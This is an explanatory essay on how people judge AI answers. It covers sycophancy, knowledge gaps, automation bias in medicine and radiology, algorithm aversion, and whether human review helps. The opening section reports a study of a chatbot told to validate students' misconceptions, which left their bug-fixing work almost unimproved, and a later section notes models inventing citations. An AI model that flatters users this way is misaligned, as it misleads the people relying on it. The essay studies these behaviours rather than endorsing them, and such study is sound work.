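Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied how chatbot sycophancy affects people doing practical work. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. They used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, both running on GPT-4.1.

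With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing all the errors. With the sycophantic one, they achieved about 5%, which was not measurably better than zero. They brought similar numbers of misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on each about equally often. But the sycophantic chatbot supported their misconceptions, so they spent more time on changes that could not help. One student received code for an irrelevant fix and spent much of the session trying to make it run.

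This gap is probably larger than users would see when switching between ordinary chatbots. Bo and colleagues instructed one chatbot to validate the students' beliefs. They also gave both chatbots a list of each student's misconceptions, which another model had identified using the answer key. A normal assistant would have to find the mistakes itself. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had only 24 students.

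Correction did not always work. One student believed that a program was not overfitting (fitting the training data so closely that it does badly on new data). The corrective chatbot explained that it was, but the student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because it had disagreed. Confirmation bias had led the student to reject a correct answer.

The students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. Half noticed no difference between them, and another five noticed only things like tone or formatting. Several blamed their own questions for the sycophantic chatbot's poor advice. Only seven described anything like excessive agreement, and noticing it did not help them identify which advice was wrong. One of the seven said wrong information is easy to spot in a field one knows well, but here "I can't really tell if they were giving me wrong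 info".

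## Lacking the knowledge to judge

Even an unbiased reviewer needs knowledge to check an answer against. They may need to know about the subject, the existing literature, the local context of the decision, or how language models fail. People often have only some of this knowledge.

### Four knowledge gaps

The most obvious gap is in an evaluator's knowledge of the subject's facts and methods. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answered questions about scientific papers. One question was about "BVI noise", short for blade-vortex interaction noise. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed the wrong kind of physical term. A careful outsider might notice that "problem" doesn't begin with an I, but only someone who knew the physics would see that the rest of the discussion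 was wrong too.

A reviewer can also understand every line of an answer and still misjudge it because she doesn't know what other people have published. For example, a chemist might approve a model's idea for an experiment if she hasn't read the paper in which another laboratory tried it and failed.

Judging advice can require local context, because advice that is sound in general may be wrong for a particular place or person. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK asked chatbots for medical advice. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended calling both a partial US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Most people in Britain would notice the mistake, but a recent arrival might not. Other gaps in context are harder to spot. A manager who doesn't know that a customer has already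 complained twice may approve a cheerful letter that will make the customer angrier.

A reviewer may not know how language models fail. Two of Bean and colleagues' participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Someone who knows that models can be this inconsistent might ask again in different words. Another participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

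### Published solutions to "open" problems

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive mistakenly announced a breakthrough because of a gap in knowledge of the literature. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists many of them on a website and marks each as open or solved. As The Decoder explains, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

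Two other mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that they used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten of the open problems. Sellke posted that these problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references he had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

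The error was in calling the problems unsolved, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed it. The model doesn't seem to have misled anyone. It supplied references to existing papers, which a person then misdescribed.

Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake with a proof that a model had written itself. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted it as a solution to Problem 333, believing that a language model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own for the first time. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published an answer in 1977. Barreto wrote that he had "fallen for this twice now", as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. Another problem that AI seemed to have solved, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical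 olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

Professional researchers face the same difficulty. A team led by Google DeepMind used AI to examine 700 problems marked open on Bloom's site, and experts then evaluated the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 problems with answers, of which five seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature. Quanta Magazine counts four as new and nine as already in the literature. On either count, most of the 13 already had a published answer.

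AI has since solved open problems outright. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture Erdős made in 1946. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

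A computer check of this kind lets a reviewer know that an argument is valid without following it, but it can't show whether someone has already published the result. That hardly mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, which every mathematician knew to be open, but it was the only difficulty with Problem 333.

### Not knowing what one doesn't know

Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets from language models, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who can. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that other people have an AI generate a proof, check it and write the paper, and then post 100 to 200 pages that no human has read.

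A second-order gap is a lack of knowledge that a person is unaware of, as when someone trusts a proof without realising that they can't judge it. The gap makes errors harder to spot and also removes the person's reason to withhold judgement or ask for help.

Missing knowledge can lead someone to misapply the earlier rule for deciding when to check. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about a lease. Accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 5 units, rejecting a right one means a loss of 1, and checking means a loss of 0.5. The answer has a 70% chance of being right, so the tenant should check it. But the tenant doesn't know that the law has exceptions, feels 95% sure the answer is right, and accepts it. The expected loss from accepting is 1.5 units, compared with 0.5 from checking.

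The best-known evidence for second-order gaps is a 1999 paper by the psychologists Kruger and Dunning, cited in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). They found that the lowest-scoring quarter of students placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. However, this gap could appear even if weak students were no less aware of their own ability than other students. If all students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 25.

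*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a research review, concludes that using language models can improve people's work while making them worse at judging their own performance. Using a model also seems to shrink the usual differences in confidence between more and less skilled people. If so, a reviewer's confidence is a weaker sign of their knowledge when they work with a model.

Asking people how well they handle AI may not be a reliable way to find out. In an experiment with a science task, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own competence with AI predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on the task.

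### Members of the public with medical questions

Lay people with a medical question usually don't know enough medicine to judge an answer, and they may also not know which facts to give the model. Bean and colleagues' experiment partly separates these two problems.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old man suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each of the 1,298 participants imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all of which are long out of date. The others could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly relied on web search or their own knowledge.

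People with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was not measurably different from people without one. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, and people without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If chatbot users named one about a third of the time, this implies that the others did so a little under half the time.

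The models did far better on their own. The table shows how often each model mentioned at least one relevant condition when the researchers gave it the full scenario and when it talked with a participant.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, then, success had already fallen from about 95% to 69% before participants judged any suggestions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models sometimes made mistakes too. For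 example, one gave too much weight to a mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the problem.

Success then fell by at least another 34 percentage points, because participants often left the relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

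A user who supplies too little information can get an answer that is reasonable given what they wrote but wrong for their condition. Suppose someone reports a bad headache but doesn't say that it came on suddenly. The model might suggest a migraine, and a doctor who read only the conversation might agree. The doctor would have to ask how the headache began, because more scepticism or medical knowledge would not reveal that fact.

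Participants may have left out symptoms because they didn't know which details mattered or because they were in a hurry. They hadn't forgotten the symptoms, since they had the scenario in writing. Real patients know more about their own bodies than any scenario contains, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as a symptom, and they may be frightened. Bo and colleagues cite research on programming in which novices had similar trouble asking a model for help and verifying what it produced.

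The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did. One possible reason is that a model has enough medical knowledge to describe the case well and recognise a good suggestion, even when playing someone without that knowledge. Tests with simulated patients may therefore miss real patients' knowledge gaps.

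Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, which could reduce the loss at the start of the conversation. The chatbot in Tao and colleagues' hospital trial, for example, asked patients about their symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether the people using them will benefit.

### How far expertise protects

Experts generally accept fewer wrong AI answers than lay people do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than other clinicians. But even people with long experience miss a large share of errors.

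The best-known figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

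| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, correct suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists scored within three percentage points of each other. A hospital that saw only those results could not have told which radiologists were better at catching a wrong suggestion. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones and did no worse on the correct ones. So they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to follow advice.

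This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far more than in systems hospitals use. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone. Correct suggestions may have helped them, which could explain some of the gap between the two columns.

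Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received incorrect advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so clinicians may follow a confident second opinion whatever its source.

A newer experiment found a larger benefit from training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written cases and found that the odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were 0.09 times those among the junior ones. If juniors showed the bias in half of their decisions, seniors would show it in about 8%. In Dratsch and colleagues' results, the rough equivalent is 0.30, which compares the odds of a wrong rating among very experienced and inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong. Both samples are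 small, and the researchers in the newer experiment say their result should be confirmed in larger groups.

Expertise can also make people more likely to reject correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Experts may therefore accept fewer wrong answers because they are more reluctant to accept any advice, as well as because they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

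### Trained doctors and planted errors

Knowing how language models fail might protect doctors where medical knowledge alone doesn't. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had medical degrees and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

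Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference material and look at recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

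Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each one came from. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

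The figures for the top choice are average scores, not the share of correct diagnoses. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a clinically reasonable alternative earned 9 and an incorrect one earned 0.

These averages understate the effect of a single bad recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If those doctors scored 84.9% on their three unaltered cases, as the other group did overall, they must have averaged about 62% on the altered ones, which is 23 percentage points lower. This estimate assumes that an error in one case didn't affect the doctors' work on the others, though a doctor who noticed one error might have become warier.

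A trial with 44 doctors can establish an effect this large, because the researchers assigned them at random and even the smallest effect in the interval is a loss of 8 points. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate depends noticeably on the statistical adjustment, which raises the difference in reasoning scores from 11.6 to 14.0 points. The trial also tested only three altered recommendations, and errors that are easier or harder to spot could give quite different results.

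The more important limits come from the trial's design, and a larger sample would not remove them. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. There was also no group without AI. Some of the 14-point difference could therefore come from correct recommendations raising one group's scores, rather than from bad advice lowering the other's.

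The researchers planted the errors, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so GPT-4o's age matters little. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* went on to test a way to prompt doctors to look more critically.

### Experts who did not check the citations

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested experts under conditions close to ideal for catching errors. They recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and asked a question-answering system 12 questions about them. They then read the answers for the first time, thinking aloud and noting anything wrong. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model now far behind current ones, so it made more mistakes than they would.

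All ten experts found incorrect statements and important omissions without any prompting. They were also good at noticing when an answer was true but irrelevant. One asked how a diffractive optic is made and received an accurate description of its properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the expert said, but it didn't answer the question. Another worried that readers who didn't know a paper couldn't tell when the system had ignored an important section of it.

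Yet only one of the ten experts set out to check the citations. Another happened to notice a faulty one because it got the expert's own name wrong. In the second half of the session, the researchers gave the experts a list of specific problems to look for. A table in the paper shows that the number who found citation errors rose from one to eight, but the text names only five who found them with the list.

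Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts may not have known that models often invent citations. If so, the seven of the ten who already used language models for research or general questions had not learned this from ordinary use. The researchers also point out that looking up bibliographic details is tedious when time is short. The experts may also have seen little reason to look up references in answers about their own papers.

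Some of the improvement may have come from a second look rather than from the list, since the list always came after the free reading. Ten people from one research centre are also too few to say how often experts in general check citations. But it is striking that most of these scientists, who could spot a subtle mistake in the physics of their field, did not look up the citations, which takes no expertise.

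### Having knowledge and using it

A reviewer catches an error only if they could recognise it and actually do the work of checking. If k is the share of errors that a reviewer would recognise on checking, and u is the share of those that they do check, then

share of errors caught = k × u

For the NASA experts' citations, k was high and u was low, so more training in the subject would help little. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem. They researched each answer for about 20 minutes but often lacked the knowledge to see when it was wrong, so more time would probably not help them much.

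Most experiments can't separate the two, because they don't measure what people would have noticed without the AI. A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews does measure this. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI.

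Without help, the readers found 71% of these cancers, so they knew enough to find that many. With the AI, they found only about 55% as many, and lack of knowledge can't explain the fall. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

Knowledge is also harder to use on some tasks than on others. A radiologist can inspect a marked area of a mammogram in moments, but checking a suggested diagnosis for a complicated illness may take almost as much reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez proposes this as one reason AI has helped doctors more with finding abnormalities in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea. If the idea is right, experts may be least likely to use their knowledge when checking the answers for which it matters most.

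## Rejecting answers that are correct

Missing knowledge can also make a reviewer reject a correct answer. Suppose a solicitor has drafted a contract, and a chatbot correctly warns her that a recent ruling makes one clause unenforceable. If she has never heard of the ruling, she may think the chatbot invented it. She might also dismiss the warning because it came from a machine, because she has already decided the clause is sound, or because accepting it would mean admitting a mistake to her client.

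Dismissing the warning is algorithm aversion only if the reason is that a machine produced it. The opposite, algorithm appreciation, also happens. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines it as being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

As with anchoring and confirmation bias, changing one thing at a time would show why the solicitor rejected the warning. If she accepts the same warning when she thinks a colleague wrote it, the cause was algorithm aversion. If she accepts it after reading the ruling, the cause was missing knowledge. If she accepts it about someone else's contract but not her own, she is probably protecting her work or her first opinion.

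Real cases seldom allow such tests. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as an example of harm from algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. But the crew were under extreme stress and had formed their own view, so they might have rejected the same information from a fellow officer.

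### When people prefer a machine's advice

Two influential papers seem to contradict each other. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a 2015 paper found that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's, while a 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from AI. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports that people in the 2015 work discounted an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed humans. Trusting an adviser less after a mistake is reasonable, but it doesn't justify switching to a worse one.

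*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to explain the difference. People had a modest preference for AI, of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment, as in fraud detection. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. For example, people tend to resist AI in therapy and job interviews, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

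These figures describe preferences, which aren't necessarily mistakes. A person who wants a human therapist hasn't rejected a correct answer. The belief that AI is less capable may also be true for the given task.

Aversion seems to be fading too. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. It was close to zero in the most recent years, and smaller in more realistic studies. In the experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or had no discussion. They judged the chatbot more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations were much the same in all three groups. So people may think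 well of an adviser without acting on its advice.

There is less evidence on whether people reject correct answers to defend their work or status. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites research in which algorithm aversion was often stronger among experts, who have more status to lose. But experts also have better answers of their own, so some of their reluctance may be justified. MIT reports that people in countries with low unemployment are more favourable to AI. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers behind the 163-study analysis, attributes this to less fear of being replaced, but such countries differ in many other ways.

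### The same text under a different label

Researchers can test for algorithm aversion directly by changing only who people believe wrote a text. In *Human or machine?*, participants rated and revised translations labelled as human or AI work. Translations with the human label scored an average of 13.67 out of 15 for quality, compared with 12.35 for those with the AI label. Participants also made more revisions to the translations with the AI label (7.48 versus 6.35). If the label alone prompted the extra revisions, they were wasted effort, and some may have replaced good wording.

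Readers may mark down AI-labelled work because they assume it took less effort. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* found this with short-form online content, where an "AI-generated" label lowered people's valuations but a "human-made" label did not raise them. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read very short stories with a human label, an AI label or none. The labels did not consistently change average ratings, but people who thought a story had taken more effort enjoyed it more. Effort may matter when judging a story, but not when checking whether a tax calculation is right.

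Labels seem to matter less when people judge arguments or advice. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on persuasion or on how accurate people thought the message was, even though 92% of those who saw a label believed it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred AI-written relationship advice whichever label it carried, contrary to the hypothesis that an AI label would lower ratings.

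Physicians in one study showed no sign of a label effect either. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate answers to difficult questions about their own patients. The median rating for AI answers was 4 out of 5 whether or not the physicians knew the source. However, the two stages used different questions, and the physicians ran the conversations themselves only when they knew the source, so the study could have missed a label effect.

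An AI label can therefore lower ratings, but it often doesn't. These experiments measured people's opinions of a text, not how often they rejected an answer known to be correct. How people treat advice in general helps explain why they reject correct advice.

### "Not in this particular case"

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people fall short of the best use of advice. The 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, estimated the direction in which some of the dots were moving together, and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. Each person worked with seven simulated advisers in turn, some better than the participant and some worse.

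On average the advisers were as accurate as the participants, so a fair compromise would have been to move halfway towards the advice. In the first experiment, participants moved only 36% of the way, but their accuracy still rose from 42% to 51%. When the adviser was designed to be 20 percentage points more accurate than the participants, their accuracy rose by 16 points but stayed 6 points below the adviser's, so they would have done better to copy the advice.

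This happened even when participants knew how good the adviser was. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants beforehand how accurate they and each adviser were. Participants moved 35% of the way toward the adviser's answer, and with the best adviser they ended up 4 points less accurate than the adviser alone.

Zonca and colleagues identify two errors. People give their own view too much weight, which is called egocentric discounting, and they fail to apply what they know about an adviser's general quality to the case at hand. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares the second error to admitting that an adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case". Participants' ratings of themselves fit this description. After each block of the first experiment, they estimated on average that they had been right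 55% of the time, about the same as the adviser. But their confidence on individual trials averaged 69%, and they were right 46% of the time.

A simple model shows why discounting does most harm when the advice is good. Suppose the person's and adviser's errors are unrelated and have variances s² and a². If the final answer gives the advice a weight of w, then

error variance = (1 − w)²s² + w²a²

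and the best weight is s² / (s² + a²). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the variance. A weight of 0.36 cuts it by 46%, so mild discounting loses little. Now suppose the adviser's typical error is half the person's, so that a² is a quarter of s². The best weight is 0.8, which leaves 20% of the person's original variance. A weight of 0.5 leaves 31%, which is worse than the 25% from copying the adviser. In the experiment, the average weight stayed below 0.5 even with the most accurate adviser.

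Participants were told that all the advisers were artificial, so the experiment can't show how much of the discounting was algorithm aversion. But earlier research found similar discounting of human advice, so much of it probably wasn't caused by the advisers being artificial.

### Doctors who had the right answer on the screen

The best-known evidence that professionals underuse language models comes from a trial with GPT-4, a model now long out of date. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

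The trial didn't count how often doctors rejected a correct suggestion, so it doesn't prove that they ignored good advice, though many people think it does. The researchers refined their own prompt for GPT-4 and gave it each case in full, while the physicians had to write their own questions. Some may never have seen the answer that GPT-4 gave the researchers. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, members of the public lost much of the models' accuracy in this way.

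Physicians do change their minds when they see a clear recommendation. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked them four questions. The physicians could revise each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. The researchers randomised which patient each physician saw, but all the physicians had access to GPT-4's advice, so some of the improvement could have come from having a second try. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle heart-tracing result that some physicians may have missed in the image.

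*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) counted how often clinicians rejected correct diagnoses from GPT-5. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, listed up to three possible diagnoses for difficult cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their lists. In 178 responses, GPT-5 was right and the clinician's first list was wrong. Clinicians corrected 85 of these lists and left 93 wrong.

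So they failed to use the correct suggestion 52% of the time, even though they could have added it without giving up their preferred diagnosis. The trial doesn't show why. They may have trusted their own reasoning too much, or the right diagnosis may have been too unfamiliar to recognise.

Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds, because the 69 seem to be all the correct first answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone.

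Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested two ways for clinicians to work with an AI on diagnoses. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared decision quality on only five cases. The table gives percentages for the first three comparisons and average points for the last.

| Comparison | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
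|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *Traditional Chinese Medicine* | 28.97 | 33.62 | 33.80 |

In each case clinicians did better with AI than without it, though the gain in the first was negligible. They never did better than the AI alone, and in the last comparison they roughly equalled it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but giving them its results did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers concluded that the radiologists had given the AI too little weight.

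### The argument that review can reduce accuracy

Results like these support an argument against routine human review:

Premise 1: On some tasks, the model alone is right more often than the reviewer alone.

Premise 2: The reviewer has the final say and can replace the model's answer.

Premise 3: The reviewer replaces more correct answers with wrong ones than wrong answers with correct ones.

Conclusion: On those tasks, reviewed answers are less accurate than the model's unreviewed ones.

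The conclusion follows, but almost all of the work is done by Premise 3. A reviewer who knows less than the model can still improve its answers by stepping in only when sure, for example to correct the spelling of a client's name. Let p be the model's accuracy, r the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils, and f the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer fixes. Then

accuracy after review = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

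Review lowers accuracy whenever rp is greater than f(1 − p). If a model is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who spoils 5% of correct answers must fix more than 20% of wrong ones to raise accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer must fix more than 95% of them. Fixing an answer is also harder than the task in the earlier example of 100 answers, where the reviewer only had to reject a wrong output, not find the right one.

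Premise 1 also needs evidence for each task. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical research in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. Models have improved since many of those comparisons, but a high score on written cases is not enough to show that the premise holds on a hospital ward.

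The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

When the AI alone was more accurate than the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the person was more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

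One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they reached 69%, 4 percentage points less than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

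These averages are a limited guide to current chatbots, because about 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options and most of the experiments predate widespread use of language models. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations, though this could be chance. The comparison is also slightly harsh on the combination, because the baseline is the higher of two measured scores, which tends to be inflated by luck.

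Later reviews have qualified the finding but not overturned it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions where people learned the correct answers as they went along. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12 standard deviations), but without it they did worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied only the feedback. Still, reviewers who find out when they were wrong may learn to stop overriding correct answers.

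In health care, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues. AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a 2026 meta-analysis limited to language models, which found possible benefits that varied by task and were very uncertain.

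### Reasons to keep the reviewer

A less accurate process can still be better if it avoids the more harmful errors. If a model is right on 95 of 100 answers, and a reviewer rejects 5% of the correct answers and fixes half of the wrong ones, review lowers the number of correct answers to 92.75. But if a needless rejection does 1 unit of harm and an accepted error does 5, as before, review prevents 12.5 units of harm and causes only 4.75.

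This reply works if rejecting an answer leads to something safe, such as a delay or a second test, but not if the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A doctor who replaces a correct diagnosis with a mistaken one does as much harm as one who accepts a mistaken diagnosis from the model. At 5 units each, the reviewer's needless rejections would do 23.75 units of harm, nearly twice what review prevents.

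A reviewer may also know something that the model doesn't. In the GPT-4 trial, clinicians had already selected and summarised the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues point this out when they warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without physicians. On a ward, someone has to interview the patient and notice what matters. If the model never receives those facts, its score on the written case is weak evidence of how often it would be right.

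Knowing something the model doesn't is the strongest reason for review, but it is easy to abuse. People who think their case is an exception may be making the mistake that Zonca and colleagues describe. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites a 2026 finding that people with private information weigh AI advice naively, so they may not use that information well. A reviewer has a much better case for overruling a model if they can name the fact it lacked, such as an allergy missing from the record.

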